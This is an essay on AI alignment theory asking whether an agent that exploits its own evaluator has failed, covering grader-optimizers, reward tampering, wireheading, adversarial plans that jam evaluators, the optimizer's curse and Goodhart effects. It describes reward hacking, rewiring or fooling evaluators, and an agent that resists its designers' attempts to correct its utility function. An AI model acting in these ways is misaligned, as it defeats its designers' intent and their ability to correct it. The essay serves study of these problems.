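# Whether an agent that exploits its own evaluator has failed

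## An agent that scores its own plans, and the puzzle it raises

A planning agent considers several plans, rates each one and carries out the one with the highest rating. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use versions of this model for both people and machines. The part of the agent that rates the plans is called the evaluator. An evaluator can give high ratings to odd plans, and an agent that searches widely for high ratings tends to find them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, say that such an agent has "exploited" its evaluator.

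To say that an agent "exploits" its evaluator suggests that something went wrong. But if the evaluator's ratings are what the agent values, a plan with an absurdly high rating is an absurdly good plan for that agent, and it is unclear what the mistake could be.

### The parts of the planner

In each round of choice, a generator proposes some plans. A world model, the agent's stored picture of how things work, predicts the outcome of each plan. The evaluator gives each predicted outcome a numerical score. The planner, which includes the generator, compares the scores and acts on the plan with the highest. If W(p) is the predicted outcome of plan p and E is the evaluator, the agent picks the plan for which E(W(p)) is largest, an operation programmers call "argmax".

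Some machines have parts that match this description fairly well. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards, may use one neural network to suggest actions, another to predict their results and a third to rate the resulting situation. A search procedure then uses all three. People have no such labelled parts, and how well the description fits them is disputed. The number of plans considered also varies enormously. Someone deciding how to get to the shop thinks of two or three, while the idealized agents of theory consider every sequence of actions available to them.

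Suppose an agent's designers meant it to want diamonds. Its evaluator gives one point for every diamond in the predicted outcome. It also gives one point for every cheap look-alike, because nothing in the agent's training forced it to distinguish the two. The agent can afford either a thousand diamonds or a million look-alikes. Its world model predicts both outcomes correctly, down to the chemistry of the stones. The diamond plan scores 1,000 and the look-alike plan scores 1,000,000, so the agent buys the look-alikes.

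The agent in this story got exactly what it expected, and that outcome had the top score. Nobody tampered with the evaluator or deceived the agent, and it didn't make the more familiar mistake of expecting diamonds and getting glass.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

The warehouse makes trouble for anyone who accepts all of the following:

- The *value claim*: the evaluator's scores settle what the agent values.
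- The *choice claim*: the agent picked the plan with the best score.
- The *failure claim*: the agent failed by its own lights.

Here, an agent fails by its own lights if it considers one plan but chooses another that is worse by its own values. If the agent failed in this sense, then some plan it considered, q, would have led to an outcome that it values more than the warehouse. By the value claim, the outcome of q scores higher than the warehouse. The forecasts were accurate, so the agent gave q that higher score when it compared its plans. But by the choice claim, no plan scored higher than the one it picked, so the claims cannot all be true.

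The argument depends on two conditions. First, the forecasts must be right. A wrong forecast can give a plan a better score than its real outcome would earn, and then all of the claims can be true together. Second, the agent must have considered the better plan. An agent that never thought of a better plan may be unimaginative, but it has not misjudged anything.

People who give up the value claim say that the scores are the agent's guesses about something else, and that the agent guessed badly about the look-alikes. They then have to explain what the guesses are about. Some say they are about idealized values, roughly what the agent would value if it knew more and had thought for longer. Others prefer something more accessible, such as the difference between how good a plan looks beforehand and how good the agent judges it to have been afterwards.

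It is simpler to give up the claim that the agent failed. On this view, the agent did very well, and only the people who wanted diamonds were disappointed. This follows directly if we take the value claim literally, though it sounds perverse at first.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner challenges the choice claim by denying that a sensible agent searches for the highest score across all the plans it could conceive. In his view, its values affect which plans come to mind and which lines of thought it pursues. In his example, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman draw up different lists of plans, rather than scoring the same list differently, because each has spent years learning to plan for different things. This seems right about people, and it makes the warehouse less likely. But it leaves open whether the warehouse, once full, is a mistake, and an agent that considers only five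 plans may still find that the fifth one is look-alikes.

### Estimating and terminal evaluators

Whether an agent that exploits its own evaluator has failed depends largely on what the scores are for. The scores from an *estimating evaluator* are the agent's guesses about something else it cares about, while those from a *terminal evaluator* aren't meant to track anything else it cares about.

Two versions of the diamond agent show the difference. The first cares about crystals of carbon and gives points for sparkle and hardness because it takes them as signs of carbon, so its evaluator is an estimating one. If it learns that the evaluator has been giving full marks to stones with no carbon in them, it has reason to regret the warehouse and change how it scores. The second values sparkle and hardness for their own sake. Even if it knows that its stones contain no carbon, it has no reason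 to regret the warehouse or change its scoring.

Both agents assign the same scores, pick the same plan and fill the same warehouse. Both also have the same sequence of generator, world model, evaluator and planner, so the two can't be told apart from a diagram of the parts. They differ in whether they treat their own scores as open to correction, and by what.

An agent's evaluators can't all be estimates of something else. If the scores are guesses about carbon, then the agent cares about carbon either for its own sake or as a sign of something else, and the same question comes up about that. So calling an evaluator an estimate only postpones the puzzle. We still have to say what determines the thing being estimated, and why that thing, rather than the scores the agent acts on, counts as what the agent values.

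### Failure by whose standard

An accusation of exploiting is also incomplete without a standard. An *exploiting plan* is one that the agent chose because of a feature that raises the plan's score without making the plan better by some stated standard. A *standard of error* is whatever one compares a score with when calling it too high or too low. Discussions of cases like the warehouse mix together at least three candidate standards.

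The agent failed by its designers' standard, because they wanted diamonds and got a million imitations. That failure may imply little about the agent itself, as a tabletop game shows. Suppose a game master plans a series of epic battles, but the players discover that under the house rules, bread, garlic and a weak healing potion combine into an enormous explosive. They use it to blow up the final villain in a minute. This ruins the game master's evening, but the players haven't misjudged anything and may be having a wonderful time.

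The process that shaped the agent supplies another standard, which can differ from the designers'. Suppose the agent's trainers gave rewards after only glancing at each stone. A look-alike would have earned the same reward as a diamond, so the warehouse is a success by the standard the training applied and a failure by the one the trainers intended. If they had tested every stone in a laboratory, it would fail by both standards. Humans are in a similar position with respect to natural selection. One participant in the debate over Turner's work imagined a person who cares about saving lives and so helps people freeze their heads, hoping that someone will later upload their minds to a computer. Uploaded people have no genes, so the scheme is hopeless as a way of passing on genes, but hardly anyone would conclude that this person had misunderstood their own values.

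The agent can also be judged by its own standard, and the three claims concern only that standard. Evidence that the agent let its designers down, or departed from what training rewarded, does not show that it failed by its own standard. Such evidence could still matter indirectly. If the agent cares about what its designers intended, for instance, then letting them down counts against it by its own standard. But whether it cares depends on the particular agent, and does not follow from its having had designers.

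### Turner's two children

This form of the puzzle grew out of several essays Turner published in 2022. In them, Turner imagines a mother whose son is idling at school and who can choose how to change him. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this version of the boy "value-child". Or she could make him care about doing whatever *she would evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this version "evaluation-child".

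Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother that gives each plan one mark for work and one for behaviour, then adds them up. He does whatever gets the highest total. At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child gets cleverer. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her scores plans slightly higher when the gym teacher is nearby, so he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later he discovers that if he writes a certain string of scribbles on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million, compared with 8 or 9 for an ordinary good plan.

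Turner uses the term *grader-optimizer* for an agent like this, whose final aim is to find plans that receive high evaluations. Having an evaluator is not enough to make an agent a grader-optimizer. Turner says that a man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not one, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. The grader also need not physically exist. It could be the verdict Albert Einstein would give if he thought about the plan for a while. So this worry is separate from the worry that an agent will break into the machinery that produces its rewards.

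The boundary is harder to draw than the examples suggest. Turner sketched a program for a value-child agent. It starts from an empty plan, samples five changes at a time, and keeps a change if the agent's diamond evaluator then gives a higher score. One reader objected that this looked like an ordinary optimizer of the evaluator's output. Turner conceded that he had no exact definition of the distinction, but said that a grader-optimizer version of the program would score outcomes by how highly the diamond evaluator rates them, instead of by the diamonds in them, and that its training would have taught it to propose plans for fooling that evaluator.

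That difference is real, but it doesn't change the warehouse case. The look-alike agent counts stones and has no interest in ratings as such, so it is not a grader-optimizer. Evaluation-child is a poor example of an agent failing by its own standards, because he wants high ratings from his model of his mother, and the blackboard supplies them. A value-child whose idea of hard work is slightly off is a harder case. The same reader described an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things, and who enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

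Turner expects better of value-child because of a theory of values he developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, describes the theory. A *shard* is a learned, context-dependent influence on decisions. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger and spread to similar situations. A person's values are a large collection of such influences. A taste for candy might include one tendency to plan a detour when hungry and near a shop, and another to reach for candy when it is in view.

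On this account, shards push the agent's thinking towards some plans and away from others, and a shard need not produce any overall score that the agent could maximize. Turner concludes that an agent need not optimize against its own values, because those values steer its thinking and no search inside the agent is aimed at activating them as strongly as possible. He expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to go further and avoid plans that would fool it.

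Turner also records an objection from an exchange in a shared document. His correspondent suggested that an agent looking for plans its shard favours cannot be looking for errors in the shard, because "there is no such thing as an error in the shard". The correspondent anticipated the reply that the errors exist from the human's point of view, as gaps between what the shard favours and what people want. Turner rejected this description. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child just wants mocha and is not searching for drinks that the child overrates by Turner's standards.

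This is a good answer for the designers' standard, but not for the agent's own. If a shard's pull towards look-alikes is just another taste, like the taste for mocha, the look-alike agent has made no error. But Turner expects agents to avoid fooling themselves, which requires that some of their evaluations be too high by their own standard. When a plan would mislead the agent about what will happen, the agent's forecasts can supply that standard, since it can foresee that the plan will yield few diamonds. In the warehouse, however, the forecast was correct, so it can't supply the standard. Turner also doubts that people's shards approximate an underlying ideal utility function, so he can't easily take the standard from one either.

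## Errors of prediction and errors of scoring

Predicting a plan's outcome and scoring that outcome are separate steps, and either can go wrong without the other. Turner and his commenters often use the word "grader" for both steps together, which hides the difference.

Write U(o) for the score that the evaluator gives to an outcome o. Agents are rarely certain what will happen, so a planner usually works with an average. It multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the results:

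EU(p) = Σ P(o | p) × U(o)

The agent compares plans by their expected utility (EU) before it acts. Afterwards, the evaluator used to calculate EU gives the actual outcome, o\*, a score, U(o\*).

A *prediction error* is a wrong forecast of what a plan would bring about. A *scoring error* is a wrong score for an outcome that the agent forecast correctly. Let S(o) be the score an outcome deserves by some standard of error. The amount by which the agent overrated a plan then splits in two:

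EU(p) − S(o\*) = [EU(p) − U(o\*)] + [U(o\*) − S(o\*)]

The gap between EU(p) and U(o\*) involves only the agent's own scoring, but calculating the gap between U(o\*) and S(o\*) requires a standard other than U.

A gap between EU(p) and U(o\*) doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. A plan with an even chance of 100 diamonds or none has an EU of 50 but never yields 50. An agent that ends up with none may have been unlucky. In the example that follows, the agent is sure of every forecast, which rules out luck.

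### Four plans for getting diamonds

As in the warehouse case, U gives one point per stone, whether diamond or look-alike. The agent considers four plans:

- Plan A is to buy ten diamonds from a dealer.
- Plan B is to dig a mine that holds 50 diamonds according to a faulty survey. The mine is empty.
- Plan C is to buy 40 look-alikes, in full knowledge of what they are.
- Plan D is to rewire the evaluator so that it reports 1,000 whatever happens. This produces no stones.

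| Plan | Forecast | EU(plan) | U(real outcome), by today's evaluator | Diamonds obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 50 diamonds | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 look-alikes | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | No stones, and an evaluator that reports 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks plan B, which has the highest EU, and ends up with an empty hole. Its own evaluator scores that result 0, but would have scored the result of plan A 10 and the result of plan C 40. The agent had considered both plans. So it failed by its own standard, and we can tell this without knowing what the scores are for. Even if U is terminal, the agent wanted fifty stones and got none. The value, choice and failure claims are all true here.

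If the agent had every reason to trust the survey, its choice was sensible even though the result was bad. A better forecast would have led to a better result by the agent's own scoring.

Turner accepts that the agents he favours can make this kind of mistake. A correspondent suggested to him that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him less distractible, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that value-child could do something this stupid and called it an upward error in evaluation, but argued that value-child isn't looking for such errors on purpose. Value-child's scoring may be fine, but he wrongly predicts the result of the surgery.

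If the agent gets an accurate survey, Plan B's score drops to 0 and the agent buys the look-alikes. It expects 40 of them and gets 40, and U gives the result 40 points both before and after the purchase. As in the warehouse, the agent's predictions and scores are consistent, so the purchase could be an error only by a standard other than U.

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, treats these two kinds of error differently. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) observe that standard frameworks handle uncertainty about facts but assume fixed values. These frameworks can describe an agent that learns the mine is empty, but they have no natural way to describe one that learns it was wrong to care about sparkle. London and Mohseni extend one of them, the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, to let an agent refine its values, and they prove a theorem about the value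 of such refinement that parallels the usual one about the value of information.

### Where the forecast ends and the score begins

Plan C requires an agent that recognizes look-alikes in its forecasts but still scores them as highly as diamonds. Two commenters on Turner's work used the example of money to argue over whether such an agent is likely. A critic of Turner's view described an agent that wants a million dollars and could "fool" itself in two ways. It could tamper with its own mind until it believed it was rich, but its forecast would show a poor agent with a false belief, and the evaluator would score that badly. Or it could print counterfeit notes. If training had left it with an evaluator that scores counterfeits as highly as real money, the agent would be perfectly satisfied, and only the people who trained it would have a problem.

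The other commenter found the counterfeiting agent strange because its world model must distinguish counterfeit notes from real ones to plan the printing, yet its scoring must not depend on the difference. The commenter asked why information available for planning would not reach the part that scores. The critic replied that a value function only has to return big numbers for some situations and small numbers for others, which requires no knowledge or thought.

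The critic is right that the combination is possible. A function can ignore part of its input, and a person can know that a stone is glass and love it just as much. But the objection gives some reason to expect training to produce such an evaluator less often when the scoring part learns from the same detailed description of the world that the planner uses.

The exchange also shows that the boundary between forecast and score can be hard to place in a real machine. In reinforcement learning, a "value function" usually estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, so it is partly a forecast. If it overrates a counterfeiting plan because its estimate leaves out the arrest, that is a prediction error, even though it occurs in the component that assigns scores.

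The content of the forecast matters too. Someone who buys a fake diamond because a respectable jeweller vouched for it has wrongly forecast getting a diamond, as in plan B. If the buyer knew the stone was fake, the forecast was correct, as in plan C. An observer who saw only the purchase couldn't tell which had happened.

A single rule for scoring plans can also be open to both kinds of error. Turner considers a rule that models a plan's consequences 100 years ahead and counts the diamond crystals that exist at that moment. A plan might score too well because the model mispredicts the consequences, which is a prediction error, or because the rule counts the wrong crystals. The agent might also arrange for a great many diamonds to exist briefly in the hundredth year. The forecast and the count would then both be accurate, and the plan would fall short only by the standard of people who wanted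 diamonds that last.

### Rewiring the evaluator

When people talk of an AI system "hacking its reward", they usually mean something like Plan D. Whether the agent has a reason to choose this plan depends on which number it is trying to maximize.

Some agents forecast the signal each plan will produce and choose the plan with the largest one. They value plan D at 1,000 because the evaluator will report 1,000 after the rewiring. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents of this sort, whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals.

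Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains the problem and a repair by imagining that the designers put the calculation of utility in a box. If the box sends rewards to an agent that wants rewards, the agent can learn to modify or remove the box, and will do so if that brings in more reward. The repair is to have the agent use the box for planning. The agent runs each possible future through the box as it is now and picks the future with the highest score. Tampering with the box in a future doesn't raise that future's score, because the current, untampered box calculates it. In the diamond example, today's evaluator would give 0 to a future with no stones and an evaluator stuck at 1,000.

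*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this contrast in theorems. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its designers hope it will look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

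A *hedonistic* agent, in their terms, judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step. A *realistic* agent judges every future step by the utility function it has now, and also takes into account that a modified version of itself will behave differently. With γ as a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, the agents maximize the expected values of these sums:

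- Hedonistic: u₂(step 1) + γ u₃(step 2) + γ² u₄(step 3) + …
- Realistic: u₁(step 1) + γ u₁(step 2) + γ² u₁(step 3) + …

Here u₁ is the original utility function, and u₂, u₃ and so on are possible replacements. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. If the agent types the command, every later function returns 1, and the hedonistic sum is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. No policy can do better, because no step can score above 1. The realistic agent foresees that its modified self will have no reason to play well. If careless play earns 0.1 per step by the original function, typing the command is worth only 1, so the agent leaves its utility function alone.

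Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy in any environment. A realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal will modify itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. At each step of the proof, if the agent has acted optimally so far, adopting a policy that would do worse after some possible observation lowers the expected total utility, so the agent won't adopt it. The designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, but the proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

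They also describe an *ignorant* agent, which judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. It is indifferent to modifying itself because it doesn't see that the modification will change its behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. This is a prediction error, much like trusting the survey of the mine, except that the agent is wrong about its own future behaviour.

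It is less clear that the hedonistic agent has made an error. Everitt and colleagues measure every agent's performance by the original utility function, assuming it captures what the designers want. By that measure, a hedonistic agent can do arbitrarily badly. But its goal was to make its later evaluations high, and they are as high as possible. So an agent that understands plan D doesn't choose it by mistake. It either rejects the plan, because its current evaluator scores the plan 0, or chooses it because it wants exactly what the plan delivers.

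Everitt and colleagues point out that if a realistic agent's original utility function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it, because it judges the future by its present function. Suppose the designers of the agent with the four plans offer to rewrite U so that it counts only diamonds. The agent foresees that it would then buy ten diamonds, which the current U scores at 10, while leaving U alone leads to 40 look-alikes and a score of 40. It rejects the repair for the same reason that it rejects plan D.

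Dewey's alternative is a *value learner*, an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function and treats its observations as evidence about it. *Value learners & wireheading* describes such an agent as looking through possible future histories and scoring each one using the beliefs about utility it would hold if that history came about. This can be sensible, though it sounds hedonistic. A drone delivering a sandwich should count going to your office as a success in futures where it learns that you are there, and going to your home as a success in futures where it learns that you stayed in. A fixed rule determines what counts as evidence. If the drone rewired its own evaluator to report 1,000, then under a sensible rule, that would not be evidence that anyone had received a sandwich.

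None of this helps if the agent can falsify what its evaluator receives. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it gives high rewards without a win. In the diamond example, the agent might tape a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera. An evaluator that scores predicted diamonds gives this plan 0, while one that scores predicted camera images gives it a high score. The agent has forecast the images correctly and its evaluator is intact, so the photograph belongs with plan C rather than plan D. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems, each with its own design principles.

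The trouble with inputs may be hard to avoid when an agent learns its goal from rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes people who send an agent a large reward when something in the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to work out what that something is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the people send a reward every time they approve of the world.

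### Plans that corrupt the evaluation

Turner says Demski's repair doesn't address the problem he has in mind. Evaluation-child has no wish to tamper with his model of his mother. He already does what the repair recommends by running possible futures through that model as it stands. He still ends up at the blackboard, because the model gives that plan its absurd score as soon as he considers it.

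A fifth plan for the diamond example is based on the blackboard. Its description contains a string of symbols that makes the scoring program malfunction and return 5,000. If the agent carried out the plan, it would get no stones. Unlike plan D, this plan affects the evaluator before the agent has chosen anything. Using today's evaluator does not prevent this, because the plan's description makes that evaluator malfunction.

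Turner gives a more elaborate version. The designers define a plan's score as the number that a group of enhanced humans would write down after thinking about the plan for 5,000 years. He argues that, among the enormous number of possible plans, some sequence of commands will impair all of these humans and make them stop early and write down a huge number. Similarly, some inputs to ordinary software crash a program or take control of it. A milder version can happen in people. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury goods leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, which makes the plan appeal to their wish to help others too. He identifies this with motivated reasoning.

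Under the jamming plan, the rule "one point per stone" gives the outcome 0, but the jammed machinery that is meant to apply the rule returns 5,000. This isn't quite a prediction error, since the agent may know that it will get no stones. It also differs from plan C, where the evaluator works normally and gives points for look-alikes.

Whether the agent has failed therefore depends on what "the evaluator's scores" means in the value claim. If it means the rule, the agent has chosen a plan worth 0 over one worth 40, and has failed by its own standard even if the rule is terminal. If it means whatever number the evaluator outputs, then 5,000 is the true score and the agent has not failed. The rule seems the more natural reading, since few people would say that a stuck calculator key changes the correct sum. But this reading is easier to apply to a program with a written specification than to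 a person or a neural network, where the rule has to be inferred from the outputs. A useful check is to score the same outcome again under a plainer description. If the score falls to 0, the original score came from the wording of the plan, not from the outcome.

### What "my grader is mistaken" can mean

The distinction between forecast and score also settled part of an argument about Turner's central claim. One of his defenders had argued that grader-optimization works against itself, so any agent, even one with goals people dislike, should reject it on reflection. A critic replied that this makes sense only if the agent thinks its grader might be wrong, which requires a way of judging separate from the grader that the agent might not have. The critic's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes an externally supplied reward signal and would not serve its own interests better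 by ceasing to maximize it.

The defender admitted to having claimed too much and accepted that in some designs "my grader is mistaken" may not mean anything. The defender had been picturing a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them. From the agent's point of view, such a grader can be wrong about the consequences but not about the scores.

An agent whose scores are terminal can, it seems, be wrong in its predictions but not in its scoring, as long as the scoring machinery works. AIXI, for example, can be wrong about which actions will bring reward, but not wrong to want the reward it receives.

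The defender then added that an agent that wants its real outcomes to score well has good reason to catch errors in its forecasts. But a grader-optimizer wants a high EU(plan), whatever U(real outcome) turns out to be, so it should welcome forecasting errors that raise ratings and even study its own forecaster to find more of them. The faulty survey helps such an agent even though the mine is empty, because it led to the plan rated at 50 that the agent wanted.

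So plan B is a failure for an agent that treats U as terminal, but not for one whose only aim is a high EU. The second agent can still make mistakes. Turner describes a man, Bill, who wants only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. The critic saw nothing incoherent in this wish, but said Bill might worry that with electrodes in his brain it wouldn't really be *him* enjoying the diamonds, and might want to do a good deal of research before the operation.

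## How search picks out the errors of an estimating evaluator

An estimating evaluator can give wrong scores even when its machinery works perfectly. The diamond agent that takes sparkle as a sign of carbon will overrate some stones and underrate others. Even if these errors average out to zero, they can mislead the agent, because it acts on its highest score, and a stone is more likely to get that score if its error is positive.

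Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An agent subject to the *optimizer's curse* tends to overestimate the option it rates highest. The 
effect applies to forecasts as much as to scores. A company that surveys fifty sites and mines the most promising one should expect less ore than it estimated from the survey.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Let μ(i) be the true value of plan i and V(i) the agent's estimate of it. Assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any given set of true values, each plan's error V(i) − μ(i) averages zero. Call the plan that the agent chooses c, and the plan that is really best b. Since the agent chose c, V(c) is at least as high as V(b). Since b is really best, μ(c) is no higher than μ(b). It follows that

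V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The error on the right averages zero, because the true values alone determine which plan is b. So the error on the chosen plan averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors ever lead the agent to a worse plan. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on whether the errors on different plans are related.

The size of the overestimate depends on how the errors are distributed and how many plans are compared. Suppose every plan is worth exactly 0 and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Then the highest estimate is about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, and all of that is error. The overestimate grows slowly, reaching only about 4.9 among a million plans.

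When the plans' true values differ, a good plan can be chosen because it is better, and the overestimate shrinks. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives figures for a choice among three plans. If the true values are equal, the agent overrates its choice by 0.85 on average. If neighbouring true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, it finds the best plan 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it finds the best plan 98% of the time and overrates its choice by only 0.07. Because of a faulty simulation, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does.

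### More disappointed and better off

If all the plans have the same true value, there is nothing to gain from searching. Suppose instead that the true values vary as much as the errors do, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of any score is true value, and the chosen plan is worth about 1.8.

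An agent that expected 3.5 and got 1.8 will be disappointed, but a plan picked at random would have been worth 0. If the agent compares 1,000 plans instead of 100, the plan it chooses looks worth 4.6 but is worth 2.3. The disappointment and the true value both grow from 1.8 to 2.3, so in this normal case more search leaves the agent better off even though it is more disappointed.

It is a little hard to say whether the agent has failed. The best of its 100 plans is actually worth about 2.5 on average, so the agent usually considered a better plan than the one it chose. By the definition used for the three claims, that is failure by its own lights. But the agent could not have identified the better plan with its evaluator, and searching less would have led to a worse result.

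Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the agent knows about plans in general. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate in the normal case is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

In the example, the fraction is one half, so the agent lowers its estimate for the winning plan from 3.5 to 1.8, which on average matches the plan's true value. Choosing the top plan doesn't reintroduce the bias, because the corrected estimate is already the average true value of plans with that score, including those that rank first.

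If the errors on all plans have the same variance, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The agent picks the same plan but expects less of it. The correction still matters if someone offers the agent a sure thing worth 2. Without it, the agent would turn down that offer for a plan that looks worth 3.5 but is worth 1.8.

If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the ranking. Say plan A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 9. If m is 0 and τ² is 1, plan A's corrected value is 1.5 and plan B's is 0.4, so the agent should switch to A.

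*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents the Bayesian remedy as fairly straightforward, which it is if the agent knows m, τ² and σ². If the agent wrongly believes that its estimates for some type of plan are precise, it will mark those plans down too little. A wide search will then tend to pick plans of that type because of the error in the correction.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a *heavy-tailed* one, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. People's wealth is distributed this way, but their heights are light-tailed.

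Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of searching harder can depend on the tails of the evaluator's errors. In one of their models, an agent picks at random among all plans that score above some threshold, and a higher threshold represents a harder search. The errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value of the chosen plan falls back towards the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

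If the evaluator's errors have a light-tailed distribution, a very high score usually comes from a good plan combined with a fairly large error. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error, so it carries hardly any information about the plan.

A crude example shows the rise and fall. Suppose that true values follow the standard normal distribution, and that the evaluator is exact except for a glitch that adds a bonus of between 100 and 1,000 to one plan in a thousand, at random. These errors aren't strictly heavy-tailed, since the bonus has a maximum, but they have a similar effect over this range. The table compares them with the normal errors from before.

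| Plans compared | Normal errors: score of the chosen plan | Normal errors: its true value | Rare glitches: true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 plans, the agent probably meets no glitch, and it does better than the agent with normal errors. With 10,000 plans, it almost certainly meets several, and it picks the plan with the biggest bonus. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models (2025)*, which studies systems that choose the best of several sampled answers, uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point where more search stops adding true reward.

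If the errors are independent of the true values, too much search loses the benefit of moderate search, but the agent still does no worse on average than it would by picking at random, because a higher true value can only help a plan get a high score. Search can lead to worse-than-average plans only if the errors are related to the true values.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out cases where they are. Take true values with variance a, errors with variance b and a covariance between them of c, all normal. The expected true value of plans that score above a high threshold t is then about

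[(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)] × t

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive, so search keeps helping. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, and the agent loses a quarter of a point of value for each extra point of score. So light tails aren't enough to make search safe. The fraction could plausibly be negative for stones, if the ones that sparkle most tend to be glass.

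They also give an example with heavy tails in which the plans with the largest errors have the lowest true values. In this example, the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In one version, it falls to about a quarter of its previous value each time the threshold doubles. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a setting where the expected value falls without limit, even though the errors have a mean of zero and a small variance.

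An agent that knows only how widely its errors are spread can still bound the worst case, though the bound is large. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that choosing the highest-rated of N plans can overstate the gain by at most √(N − 1) times the standard deviation of the errors across those plans. For 256 plans, this is about 16 standard deviations, compared with roughly 2.8 when the errors are independent and normal and the plans have equal value. The worst case arises when only the chosen plan's error differs from the rest.

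Harm doesn't require extreme errors either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on deliberately altered rewards in small artificial environments, where no reward could be very large. Harder optimization eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of settings. In their explanation, the agent first improves on both rewards, then reaches the limits of what its environment allows. From there, it can raise the altered reward only by moving in a direction that may lower the true one.

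There is little evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the direct search found nothing extreme. But these models are now old, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think that the independence assumption behind their reassuring theorems probably doesn't hold in real systems.

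### Games with a known result

Games are a good place to look for such errors because they have results that don't depend on the evaluator. A chess program's evaluator estimates how good a position is, and we can measure its error against the result of the game.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named a fault of early programs the *horizon effect*. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells Berliner's best-known example. Black's pawns are about to win White's bishop, and nothing can save it. White's program looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), checks for pending captures, and then scores the position. If the bishop retreats immediately, the program finds that a black pawn can advance and trap it. So the program first offers a pawn. Black takes it, the bishop retreats, and the three half-moves are used up.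 The pawn advance that traps the bishop is now beyond the program's horizon, and the check for captures misses it because it isn't a capture.

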